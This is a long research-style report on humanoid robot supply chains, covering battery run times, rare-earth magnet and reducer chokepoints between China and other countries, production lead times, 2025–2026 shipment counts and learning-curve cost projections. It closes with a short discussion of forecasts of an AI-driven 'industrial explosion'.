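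| Unitree H1 | 864 Wh | 1.5–2 hours | Quick-swap pack |
| Unitree G1 | Not in the guide | 1–2 hours in active use | Swappable packs |
| 1X NEO | 842 Wh | About 4 hours | Charges itself, 6 minutes per hour of use |
| Tesla Optimus V2 | 2.3 kWh | About 2 hours of active work | Not in the article |
| Galbot S1 | Not in the article | Up to 8 hours | Swaps its own battery |

The Galbot figure comes from laboratory tests at an average of 60% of full speed, so it may be lower in a busy factory. Run time depends as much on what the robot is doing as on its battery. Going by their figures, the NEO uses only about 210 W on average and the Optimus about 1,150 W, though one battery is less than three times the size of the other. Zhu and Wang say that wheeled humanoids typically carry more than 1,500 Wh and run for over six hours, because rolling takes less power than walking and the base has more room.

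Swapping batteries avoids much of the limit. An Atlas battery charges in an hour and a half, and a second one powers the robot for at least two hours, so two batteries allow nearly continuous work. The commentary argues that this only turns an engineering problem into a running cost, since the operator has to buy spare packs, chargers and floor space. That seems right, but its cost estimate looks too high. It says a company needs three or four robots to cover one position over two shifts if each robot works for two hours and then charges for one. Two robots could do that by taking turns, and a third would be a spare.

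A robot that stays in one place can get its power through a cable, as factory arms do. Some drones also get power through a tether while they hover, but they have to stay close to the tether's base.

### What new cells change

The new cells of 2026 mainly make charging faster. Agility's Digit 5 uses cells from the British company Nyobolt, and according to IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026) ("Charge for 9 Minutes, Work for 90"), it should work ten minutes for every minute of charging. Its predecessor worked two. The change would raise the maximum working time from 16 hours a day to almost 22, although Agility promises only "over 20", and the robot would still have to stop every hour and a half to charge.

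Charging a robot's battery ten times as fast as the robot drains it takes a charger with ten times the robot's average power. For a 500 W robot that means 5 kW, more than an ordinary wall socket supplies. Fast charging also wears the battery out sooner, because a robot on Digit 5's schedule would charge more than 14 times a day. AAP's *CATL Unveils Six Major Innovations*, a press release, says the Chinese battery maker's latest fast-charging car cell keeps more than 90% of its capacity after 1,000 full cycles. Digit 5 would reach 1,000 charges in about ten weeks. The Next Web's *Nyobolt’s batteries charge in seconds and last 20,000 cycles* says Nyobolt's cells last 20,000 cycles, which would be nearly four years on Digit 5's schedule. Nyobolt's cells already power Symbotic's warehouse robots, but Agility and Nyobolt haven't published a cycle life for Digit 5's battery.

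Car batteries are catching up on charging speed. CATL's cell charges from 10% to 80% in 3 minutes 44 seconds, and BYD's new battery goes from 10% to 97% in nine minutes, as Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *BYD unveils world’s fastest-charging battery* (2026) reports. If robot makers can get such cells in suitable shapes, they won't depend on a single start-up for fast charging.

To run longer, robots would need batteries that store more energy per kilogram. The main candidate is the solid-state battery, which replaces the flammable liquid inside a lithium cell with a solid. Zhu and Wang report that the Chinese companies XPENG and EngineAI have already shown humanoids with solid-state batteries. But the IEA says fully solid batteries are still prototypes, cost more to make, and haven't yet shown their promised advantages in real use.

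Batteries limit how long humanoids can work, and the legged ones in the table run for about four hours at best. In a factory or warehouse, with chargers and spare packs nearby, this is now mostly a matter of cost. It remains a serious limit in a field or at a disaster site, where nobody can easily plug the robot in. Still, robot makers don't seem to treat battery life as their main problem. Zhu and Wang note that most barely mention batteries when they launch a product, because a longer run time doesn't help a robot that can't yet do the job reliably.

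### Who can get cells

McKinsey rates battery cells as low risk mainly because CATL, LG Energy Solution, Panasonic and Samsung SDI already make them in enormous numbers for electric cars. By the end of 2025, the world's factories could make more than 4 TWh of lithium-ion cells a year, according to the IEA. Zhu and Wang estimate that the 10,000 or so humanoids shipped in 2025 needed about 20 MWh of cells, or 0.0005% of that capacity. Roughly 300 electric cars need the same amount. A million humanoids with 2 kWh batteries would still need only 0.05% of capacity.

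Cells are also cheap. McKerracher, of the research firm BloombergNEF, gives an average price of $108 per kWh for finished battery packs in 2025, and $84 in China. At the average price, a 2 kWh humanoid battery would cost about $216, but McKinsey's cost shares imply $1,500 to $15,000 per robot for the battery. The difference presumably comes from designing, testing and certifying an unusual pack and making it in small numbers. According to Zhu and Wang, the American humanoid maker Figure AI has said that it can't simply reuse car batteries. A company that sells robots to factories bears these extra costs, but someone who builds a robot for their own use can skip the certification and buy a hobby pack.

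Battery cells are hard to make, and China made over 80% of the world's supply in 2025. It also made over 90% of anode material in 2024, according to Mercom India's *China’s Dominance in Critical Minerals Supply and Refining Continues*. The anode, usually made of graphite, is the side of the cell that holds the lithium when the battery is charged. *The Drone Supply Chain War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a lower figure of over 70% for graphite anodes, but it also concludes that the chokepoint is refining rather than mining.

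Other countries can't quickly replace China's battery production. The IEA says that a new cell factory often takes more than five years to get close to its planned output, and that making batteries in Europe or the United States costs up to 50% more than in China before subsidies. North American companies own over 35% of US cell capacity, excluding joint ventures with Asian firms, yet they made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold in 2025. This gap seems to be largely due to a lack of experience.

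If China stopped exporting battery cells, it could therefore do great damage, mostly to carmakers. The IEA estimates that electric-vehicle plants would lose $17 billion for every month without Chinese cells (Batteries International, *IEA report counts global cost of China's battery dominance*, 2026). CSIS warns that even modest controls on graphite could disrupt drone assembly within weeks, a serious risk for an army that needs drones in bulk.

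A Chinese cut-off would do much less to stop a small group. Korean and Japanese companies make nearly all the cells that Chinese companies don't, though many of their factories also rely on Chinese materials. The export controls that China announced in October 2025, and soon paused for a year, covered cathode materials, graphite anode materials and production equipment, according to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies* (2025). But they covered lithium-ion batteries only at 300 Wh/kg or more, which is above the best mass-market cells in the IEA's comparison. Robots also use little graphite. At CSIS's figure of up to 1 kg per kWh, all of 2025's humanoids would contain about 20 tonnes, or one truckload, so a company that feared a cut-off could stockpile years' worth.

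There is therefore some evidence that batteries limit a country that wants to produce drones or robots in huge numbers without Chinese supplies, but very little that they limit anyone who wants to build a few. Restricting battery sales would also be a poor way to control who builds robots, since two ordinary e-bike batteries hold about as much energy as the one in a Unitree H1.

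## Who makes the critical parts, and can they be replaced?

A humanoid's knee joint depends on a long chain of suppliers. The magnet in its motor starts as ore, and the gears in its reducer are cut from steel on precision machines. No country controls the whole chain, according to *RFI Response*, a submission to the US Commerce Department by CSET, the Georgetown centre that published VerWey's primer.

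### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metals that usually occur together and are so alike chemically that refiners struggle to separate them. Four of them matter for the magnets in motors. Neodymium and praseodymium, both light rare earths, make the magnet strong. Small amounts of the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium keep it strong when the motor gets hot.

A refinery separates the mined ore into pure oxides, and other plants turn the oxides into metal and then into a powdered alloy. The magnet factory presses the powder in a magnetic field to line up the grains, then sinters it (heats it until the grains fuse).

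China's share of production rises from mining to finished magnets. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of sintered magnets, up from about half in 2005, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements*. Other published figures often count something different. IDTechEx's *希土類磁石(レア・アースマグネット) 2026-2036年* ("Rare Earth Magnets") gives China 69% of mining in 2025, but that covers all rare earths, not just the four used in magnets. New American projects and higher output in Malaysia cut China's share of refining to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*.

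About half of the world's known ore reserves lie outside China, so ore isn't the main problem. However, new mines are slow to open. S&P Global puts the average lead time at 17.9 years for those that started up in 2020–2024.

The later steps need equipment that few companies outside China sell. One is grain boundary diffusion, in which a factory coats a magnet with a heavy rare earth and heats it so that the metal spreads between the grains. This often cuts the dysprosium a magnet needs by half or more, according to Alden's *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, an analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The IEA counts only one supplier of the diffusion equipment outside China and says that buying it outside China reportedly costs more than ten times as much.

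### Motors, bearings and gears

IDTechEx estimates that more than 95% of humanoid motors contain rare-earth magnets. Apart from the magnets, a motor is one of the easier parts to make. Chen (2026), in *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, describes a floor full of people winding copper wire on old-fashioned machines, next to one or two automated lines. In its 2025 accounts, Unitree valued all its machinery at only about $1.7 million.

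McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* estimates where the world's capacity for several actuator parts is:

| Part | China | Japan | Germany | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets in motors | 90% | 3% | Not separate | 7% |
| Precision bearings | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | 20% | Not separate | 50% |

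China leads in all four, but only in magnets would the rest of the world have little to fall back on.

The Harmonic Drive group dominates the market for strain-wave drives, which have long looked like a Japanese chokepoint. *Sinew*, The Body Problem's essay on robot supply chains, puts the group's share of the world market at about 85%, and CSET puts it at 80%. The group also has plants in Germany and Massachusetts, so even this concentrated business doesn't depend on a single country.

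Those shares look too high for 2025, at least if they count units. Two Chinese companies, Leaderdrive and Laifual, shipped 27.5% and 21.4% of the strain-wave drives in China's robot market that year, according to Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*. A broker's report summarised by the Chinese financial site CFi puts that market at 1.4 million drives, so together they shipped about 685,000. If Harmonic Drive still had 85% of the world market, those drives could make up at most the other 15%, and the whole market would be at least 4.6 million drives. But MarketPublishers' *Global Harmonic Drive Market Research Report 2026* puts world production in 2024 at only about 2 million. Harmonic Drive's share of revenue may well be higher than its share of units, since another broker's report on CFi says Leaderdrive's prices are 40–60% lower.

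Leaderdrive also has spare capacity. It could make 640,000 drives in 2025 and used 68% of that capacity, according to CFi. Huxiu's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026) ("Unitree Develops Its Own Reducers, Leaderdrive Prepares a Plan B") reports that the company has since postponed, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, a project that would add another million drives a year. Leaderdrive's third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告（更正后）* (2026), shows revenue up 45% over nine months, so demand isn't the problem. Huxiu attributes the delay to robot makers changing their designs so often that switching quickly between models matters more than volume. Laifual, by contrast, runs at 95% of capacity and has cut its cost per drive by 27% in a year, to 351 yuan (about $50).

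A robot maker that accepts Chinese drives can therefore probably get them. Whether they last as long as Japanese ones is less clear.

### Roller screws and machine tools

Roller screws have fewer established makers. McKinsey names the Swedish company SKF and "select high-precision Asian suppliers", but gives no market shares. Leaderdrive has set up a joint venture with SKF and is developing its own roller screws. In July, CFi summarised a broker's report that Leaderdrive was already mass-producing them. Eleven days later, it summarised another report that the company was still buying equipment and testing its process, and that 80% of the machined parts were good. The more cautious report seems more likely to be right, because brokers have an incentive to talk up a share they recommend.

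The machines that cut these parts come largely from Japan and Germany. The Body Problem cites a November 2025 assessment by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission found that Japan's Fanuc and Mitsubishi and Germany's Siemens hold 69% of China's market for computer numerical control (CNC). These companies are best known for the controllers that guide a machine's cutting tool, so a Chinese-brand lathe may still depend on a Japanese controller.

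Germany, Taiwan and Japan are the largest foreign suppliers of grinding machines to the United States by value, so the country doesn't appear to rely on China for these machines either. But about 99% of the imported machines are simple sharpeners, so the trade data provide little evidence about who could supply a grinder for the inside of a roller-screw nut.

### Why estimates of China's self-sufficiency conflict

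The same US commission estimated that China makes only about 30% of its robot components at home, and imports about 70% of its precision actuators and 90% of its ball screws. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times gives the opposite impression in *硬件短板让美国机器人行业担忧* ("Hardware Weakness Worries America's Robot Industry", 2026), quoting *Forbes* as saying that robots of every brand rely heavily on Chinese magnets, gears, actuators, bearings, circuit boards and sensors.

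Both could be roughly right. If Chinese companies buy cheap parts at home and expensive ones abroad, China's share is much higher by number of parts than by value. Some estimates also count an actuator assembled in China as Chinese even if its bearings are Japanese. The type of robot matters too, because a factory arm that has to stay accurate for years needs better parts than a humanoid used mostly for demonstrations.

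Even a two-year-old estimate can also mislead, because Leaderdrive sold 72.5% more drives in 2025 than in 2024. Many estimates don't define the market. Gasgoo's 27.5% share for Leaderdrive counts drives shipped for robots in China in 2025. humanoid.guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares* reports that J.P. Morgan puts the company at 30–40% of China's strain-wave market, and one of the CFi articles gives a figure of over 60% without explaining what it counts.

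### How three American companies buy their joints

The United States and China each depend on suppliers abroad, but American robot makers handle this in very different ways. The table follows The Body Problem's account:

| Company | Where its actuators come from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Linear actuators from Sanhua and rotary ones from Tuopu, with reducers from Leaderdrive and roller screws from Xinjian (all Chinese) | Reported by the press and analysts |
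| Figure | Designs its own motors and actuators, and assembles them in California | Figure's own account |
| Boston Dynamics | Develops them with Hyundai Mobis, a South Korean car-parts maker | Announced by Boston Dynamics in January 2026 |

Tesla designs its own motors and gearboxes, so the Chinese companies would be building to its specifications. Chinese media reported that Tesla placed a $685 million order with Sanhua, which Tesla hasn't confirmed. Sanhua and Tuopu still buy many precision parts from Japan and Europe, so a single Optimus joint may combine a Chinese magnet with a Japanese bearing. Several of these suppliers also have approval to build factories in Thailand. Trade statistics would count parts made there as Thai, even though the factories would be Chinese-owned.

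Figure's approach gives it the most control over design, but a motor made in California may still use magnets made elsewhere. The same is true of Hyundai Mobis. According to McKinsey, Elon Musk has said publicly that magnet shortages affected Optimus production.

American and Chinese robot companies overlap in how they get their parts, although Shen (2026), in *Robot supply strategies split between US in-house tech and Chinese local ecosystem*, contrasts American companies that make their own with Chinese ones that buy from a local network. Tesla reportedly buys from the Chinese network. Unitree makes its own motors and joints, but in 2025 it bought many of its arm reducers from Leaderdrive, whose share of those orders reached about 70% at one point.

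Price seems to explain much of Tesla's choice. According to Global Times, Jan Liphardt, who runs the American robot software company OpenMind, told *Fortune* that a humanoid costs 2.85 times as much to build without Chinese suppliers. In Shenzhen, Liphardt says, everything a robot maker needs is within about 10 kilometres. According to 凤凰网科技's *供应链绕不开中国* (2026) ("No Supply Chain Without China"), Teddy Haggerty, who is starting a humanoid company near New York, told *The New York Times* that companies that cut out China only end up with more expensive robots. Haggerty would rather import batteries and aluminium frames, but is also Unitree's main North American distributor and so has a reason to say this. If Liphardt and Haggerty are right, losing access to most Chinese parts would make American robots much more expensive without making them impossible to build.

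### What could replace the magnets

Humanoid robots use little magnet material for now. Alden estimates 2–4.5 kg per robot. Estimates of how many humanoids were installed in 2025 vary, but even Counterpoint Research's figure of 16,000, cited in The Body Problem, implies at most 72 tonnes of magnets. Electric cars sold that year contained about 30,000 tonnes. Robot makers could also pay more for magnets than most buyers. At a hypothetical $200 per kilogram, 4.5 kg would cost $900, or 3% of a $30,000 parts bill.

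Light rare earths are also easier to get outside China than heavy ones. Refineries elsewhere produce about 7.8 million kg of neodymium and praseodymium a year, enough for over eight million humanoids if no other industry used any. A humanoid needs only 35–79 g of dysprosium, by Alden's estimate, but hardly anyone outside China and its neighbours produces it. In Europe, dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much as in China, according to the IEA.

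Designers can reduce the need for heavy rare earths by running motors cooler, because cooler magnets need less dysprosium, or by using smaller motors with higher gear ratios. Alden says Western humanoids tend to use strain-wave drives and need about 2 kg of magnets, while Chinese ones tend to use quasi-direct drive and need up to 4.5 kg. Robot makers can therefore use more gearing in place of magnets, and Western and Chinese makers each tend to use more of whichever they can get cheaply.

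Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they are weaker, so a motor needs to be about 30% heavier to give the same torque. If a humanoid carried 12 kg of motors, ferrite versions would add 3.6 kg. At the cost of transport used earlier for walking humanoids, carrying that extra mass at 1 metre per second would take about 25 W, or 5% of a 500 W power budget. The added weight seems tolerable in a hip or shoulder, but ferrite motors may not fit in a finger, where space is tight.

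A motor can also work without permanent magnets by creating its whole magnetic field with electric current. It then needs extra current even when the joint is holding still, which heats the motor and drains the battery. Alden thinks such motors suit cars better, and that using them in more cars would free up magnets for robots. Gree, LG and Midea hold most of the patents on rare-earth-free motors, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*. Gree and Midea are Chinese, so using these motors may not avoid dependence on China either.

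Building magnet plants outside China would preserve performance but take much longer. The IEA expects existing plants outside China, even with their planned expansions, to meet well under 20% of demand outside China in 2035. Equipment for a new plant may take several years to arrive. Diversifying the whole chain, from mines to magnets, would cost about $60 billion over a decade. Buyers could bear higher prices, since tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). But investors hesitate to build a plant before customers commit to buying from it, and customers want to see that it works first.

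Demand can fall faster than new supply arrives. After China restricted exports of rare earths in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers cut the country's demand for them by 30%.

### What could replace the gears, screws and modules

Substitutes for the mechanical parts are easier to find. The waiting times below, except those for the modules, are rough guesses because companies rarely publish how long a redesign takes.

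| Part | Substitute | Main drawback | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain-wave drive | Cycloidal gear | Heavier, with less even torque | About a year to redesign the joint |
| Strain-wave drive | Low-ratio planetary gear | Needs a bigger motor and more magnets | About a year to redesign the joint |
| Roller screw | Ball screw | Carries less load in the same space | About a year to redesign the limb |
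| Chinese actuator module | Module from Taiwan, South Korea or Germany | Usually more expensive | Under two years for one supplier |

McKinsey considers cycloidal gears easier to produce in volume than strain-wave drives because more industries use them. Evidence Engineering found that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's NTN lead in cycloidal patents, so robot makers outside China have local partners. Ball screws are also a mature product, but China imports most of the ones it uses. A Chinese company that switches to ball screws because it is short of roller screws might therefore depend on Japan or Europe for them.

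The figure for modules comes from McKinsey, which describes a large car-parts supplier that went from no humanoid business to being a key actuator supplier in less than two years. Taiwanese companies are also moving from single parts to complete actuator modules for American customers, according to *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (Lin, 2026). In Europe, Schaeffler has agreed to supply more than half of the joint actuators for the London start-up Humanoid until 2031, over a million units. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* points out that those actuators will still contain magnets refined in China.

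Sources disagree about whether reducers limit robot production. The Next Web, drawing on a column by an executive at a parts company, describes the gearbox as the bottleneck, while Alden argues that precision reducers don't hold back Western robot makers. Leaderdrive's idle capacity supports Alden's view for now, but McKinsey warns of shortages at the much larger volumes it expects by 2035.

### Which parts are true chokepoints

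Magnets with heavy rare earths are the clearest chokepoint for companies outside China that want to build robots in volume. China can withhold these magnets, as carmakers discovered when it began requiring export licences in 2025. A robot maker could avoid needing them by redesigning its motors, but that would add weight and probably delay production by a year or two.

China is itself exposed to a weaker chokepoint in ball screws, CNC controllers and the most precise machine tools. Japan, Germany and several other countries would have to act together to exploit it, and their leverage shrinks each year as Chinese suppliers improve. Roller screws have few makers, but those makers are spread across Europe and Asia, so for now roller screws are more of a bottleneck than a chokepoint.

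Strain-wave drives are no longer a chokepoint for companies that can buy from both Japan and China. An American company that had to avoid Chinese parts would again depend heavily on the Harmonic Drive group, though that group is based in an allied country and has a factory in Massachusetts. Bearings, encoders, batteries, frames and assembled actuators are mostly just cheaper or quicker to get from China. So are motors, except for their magnets.

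All of this concerns countries and large manufacturers. Someone who wants five robots can buy finished motors with the magnets already inside.

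## How fast can robot production grow?

A company that can build five good robots by hand may still be years away from building five thousand. AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, says that building a working prototype, designing a robot fit for mass production, and setting up the supply chain and quality control to produce it are "entirely separate challenges" (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

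### From a prototype to thousands of robots

Engineers can change a prototype part in a day by editing the drawing and machining or printing a new one. Mass production relies on moulds and dies that each make only one shape. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Robot Supply Chain*, a report for parts suppliers, says that Figure cut the time per part by a factor of more than 30,000 when it switched to moulds and dies. At that rate, a part that took a week to machine would take about 20 seconds. But a mould becomes useless if the part changes, so the company has to freeze the design before it pays for tooling. Tesla has started producing its Optimus humanoid without fully freezing the design. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that parts of the robot are still changing, especially the hands.

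The robot maker also has to qualify its suppliers. It measures samples from each one, runs them until they wear out, and then checks that later batches match. A single late part can stop the production line. Optimus has over 10,000 unique parts, and Electrek quotes Elon Musk as saying that production will move only as fast as the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part". If each part had a 99.99% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, there would be only a 37% chance that all 10,000 arrived on time.

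Next, the factory has to raise its yield, the share of units that pass inspection. Even a small defect rate in actuators affects many robots, because each robot has many joints. If 1% of actuators are defective, 26% of robots with 30 actuators will have at least one defective actuator. The factory can test every actuator before assembly, but that takes test rigs and time.

Tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions don't fully convey, matters most here. A drawing gives a gear's tolerance, but not the reason one batch came out too large, or the way to route a cable through an elbow so that it survives years of bending. humanoid.guide says that robot cables have to withstand more than 10 million bends, and that wiring has been a production bottleneck at both Tesla and Figure.

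Ordinary assembly needs less of this skill. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) think most factory jobs wouldn't require advanced skills and workers could train while builders finish the factory. Process engineers are probably the scarce workers, especially at the companies that make gears and screws.

Finally, the company has to keep its robots working after it sells them. humanoid.guide estimates that humanoids run for 2,000–5,000 hours between failures, compared with 50,000–62,000 for mature industrial robots. At those rates, a customer running 1,000 humanoids for 16 hours a day would have three to eight breakdowns every day, while the same number of industrial robots would have one every three or four days. A maker with a large fleet in use therefore needs repair staff and spare parts, including actuators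 that could otherwise go into new robots.

### Lead times for factories and machines

Denain and Rivière give documented examples of how quickly factories can be built or converted. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Lead times for precision machinery are much harder to verify, and the only specific figure here comes from humanoid.guide, which sells its research to the industry.

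| Step | Lead time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New factory in China | Usually 10–12 months, 6–9 at best | Comparable factories |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | Comparable factories |
| Converting a US car plant | 6–10 months | Past conversions |
| Precision grinding machines | Up to 14 months | Vendor's figure only |
| Doubling world output of precision reducers | By 2028 | Denain and Rivière's projection from current expansion plans |

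If the 14-month figure is right, a Chinese company could finish its building before the grinders arrive, while a Western company starting from an empty field would wait longer for its building than for the grinders. humanoid.guide also expects thread grinding, which is needed to make roller screws, to limit production until 2027 or 2028.

A supplier with idle capacity, such as Leaderdrive, could presumably deliver standard reducers quickly. A new custom gear takes longer because the customer has to qualify it.

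### From robots to actuators and grinding machines

Figure's plan for its BotQ factory in California gives a convenient scale. According to The Body Problem, Figure wants to reach 100,000 robots and 3 million actuators over four years, or 30 actuators per robot. Not every actuator contains a strain-wave drive. Denain and Rivière's figures imply about 12 per humanoid, along with six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. humanoid.guide says that one precision grinding machine produces six to eight wave generators a day, the oval plugs inside strain-wave drives. For 100,000 robots a year:

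strain-wave drives = 100,000 × 12 = 1.2 million

output per grinder = 7 a day × 300 days = 2,100 a year

grinders = 1,200,000 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 570

Producing 100,000 robots would take about 670 grinders if each finished six wave generators a day, or 500 if each finished eight. These estimates cover only one part of one type of reducer. However, the throughput figure looks low. At that rate, a grinder running day and night would take three to four hours per part, and Leaderdrive would need about 300 grinders for wave generators alone to reach its capacity of 640,000 drives. A process ten times as fast would cut the total for 100,000 robots to 57 machines, which a large company could easily order.

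Denain and Rivière did a similar calculation for every major component, asking how many humanoids the world's current output could supply if robots got all of it:

| Component | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave drives | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
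| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These are theoretical limits, since other industries won't give up their supply. The strain-wave figure may also be much too high. It is based on world production of 12 million drives a year, but MarketPublishers put 2024 production at about 2 million. At 12 drives per robot, that would be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids. However, a shortage would probably lead many companies to move towards quasi-direct drive.

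Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière estimate that these hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot, and finger reducers are so small that existing factories may not be able to make them.

### Shipments, targets and results

About 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* (Chan, 2026). Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000. *The Body Problem* cites a lower Omdia figure for Unitree, about 4,200, while the company's own filing gives over 5,500. It attributes the gap to disagreement about what counts as a humanoid.

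The counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more. Three of the counts below come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and IDC's count comes from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026).

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |

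Counterpoint has since counted over 16,000 more humanoid shipments in the third quarter, bringing the 2026 total to over 38,000 by the end of September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) ("Global Humanoid Shipments Pass 16,000 in Q3"). The third-quarter rate is equivalent to about 64,000 a year. Shipments in the first half were nearly four times those of a year earlier, so they were doubling about every six months. The third quarter was about 45% above the average of the previous two, so the doubling time now looks closer to eight months, though one quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown.

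American companies have mostly missed their targets or left their factories underused:

| Company | Target or capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | About 10,000 robots in 2025, later cut to 5,000; 50,000 in 2026 | A few hundred at most in 2025; no published output for 2026 |
| Figure | Capacity for 12,000 a year from March 2025 | A few hundred at most in 2025 |
| Agility | 10,000 a year at its RoboFab factory | About 150–500 a year |

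Tesla's later targets come from *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (Sun, 2025). In January 2026, Musk admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his new forecast that month.

In October, Tesla announced that its first production-quality robots had come off a new line in Fremont, California. Tesla designed the line for a million robots a year and has installed most of it, but Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week. Outside customers will have to wait until around the end of 2027. 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* ("Optimus Enters Production, but Musk Cools Expectations") that Tesla's quarterly report left the space for Optimus capacity blank. At 12 strain-wave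 drives per robot, the full line would need 12 million drives a year, which is all of the world's current output by Denain and Rivière's estimate and six times the world's current output by MarketPublishers' estimate.

Chinese makers have done much better. AgiBot had built 20,000 robots in total by September. UBTech raised its 2026 forecast for its Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to at least 5,000, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* ("Humanoid Shipments Up Nearly 300% in the First Half of 2026"). But UBTech delivered only about 1,000 humanoids in the first half, so it has to ship at least 4,000 in the second to meet that forecast.

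### Do parts, reliability or demand limit output now?

Parts don't seem to be the main limit on the industry as a whole. Even by the low estimate, there are enough strain-wave gears for 170,000 humanoids a year, so the industry could more than double its third-quarter rate. A shortage can still hurt a single company, as a lack of magnets hurt Tesla.

Demand is a more likely limit, particularly for robots that do paid work. According to 杨's account of Counterpoint's figures, entertainment, education, research and data collection made up over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Another 19% went to guiding visitors or shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. Denain and Rivière think most current humanoids can't do much useful work, and Li (2026) argues in *China's humanoid robot race,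 Part 1* that production has run ahead of proven demand.

But demand is low partly because robots are unreliable and have limited skills. A robot that dances at a trade fair can fail once a month without much harm, whereas a factory would lose money on a robot that failed that often. Tesla has similar problems. Musk says that Optimus's hands, AI and durability all need work, and that the robot mustn't wear out after a month. One of the company's engineers also has doubts about the reliability of its custom gears.

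How fast production grows depends partly on software, and developing that software takes robots. Tesla's cars collect driving data from ordinary customers, but Optimus has no such fleet. Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks, so it has to make thousands of robots before it knows how useful they will be. A company without a factory can't easily do the same.

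The Body Problem argues that a US company making 150 humanoids a year can't justify the investment in local suppliers that would make its parts cheaper, so its robots stay expensive and it sells few of them.

### How far practice lowers the cost

In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage every time total output to date doubles. This pattern is called Wright's law, or the learning curve:

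new cost = old cost × (1 − saving per doubling)^(number of doublings)

humanoid.guide describes a path from $50,000 per robot today to $20,000 by 2030, so the cost has to fall to 0.4 of its present level.

| Saving per doubling | Doublings needed | Increase in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | ln 0.4 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 4.11 | 2^4.11 ≈ 17 times |
| 15% | ln 0.4 ÷ ln 0.85 ≈ 5.64 | 2^5.64 ≈ 50 times |

Counterpoint counted about 54,000 humanoids made worldwide from the start of 2025 to September 2026. From that base, total output would have to reach about 0.9 million or 2.7 million, depending on a small difference in the learning rate. At the third quarter's production rate, reaching 0.9 million would take more than 13 years, and reaching 2.7 million would take more than 40. If annual output doubled every year instead, the two totals would take about three and a half years and five years, respectively.

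Nobody knows the learning rate for humanoids yet, and adding up every company's output overstates the experience each one has gained. Unitree's work on the small G1, for example, doesn't help Tesla make fingers. Motors and battery cells are also far along their own learning curves because other industries have already made billions of them, so extra demand from robots won't make them much cheaper.

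Prices can also fall for reasons other than manufacturing experience. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese companies sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics, with prices starting at about $1,600. If prices fell 20% with each doubling of output, a 90% fall would take nearly 1,300 times the output. Simpler designs, cheaper suppliers and thinner profit margins probably explain much of the difference.

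### The case for very fast growth

Some researchers think these rates will soon be out of date because AI and robots will do the work themselves. The research organisation Forethought calls this an "industrial explosion". In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First, AI directs human workers, which could spread expert skill more widely. Robots then build factories and more robots with little human help. Eventually, machines might assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for physical output doubling every week, and treat natural resources as one of the limits.

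AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a more modest estimate, based on US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. It calculates that if AI and robots did all the work, physical output would double roughly every year instead of every few decades. The essay describes the machinery that AI would need for physical work as fairly easy to build, and so predicts that capable AI will lead to capable robots.

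Growing from 100,000 robots to about 100 million takes ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year or ten weeks at one a week.

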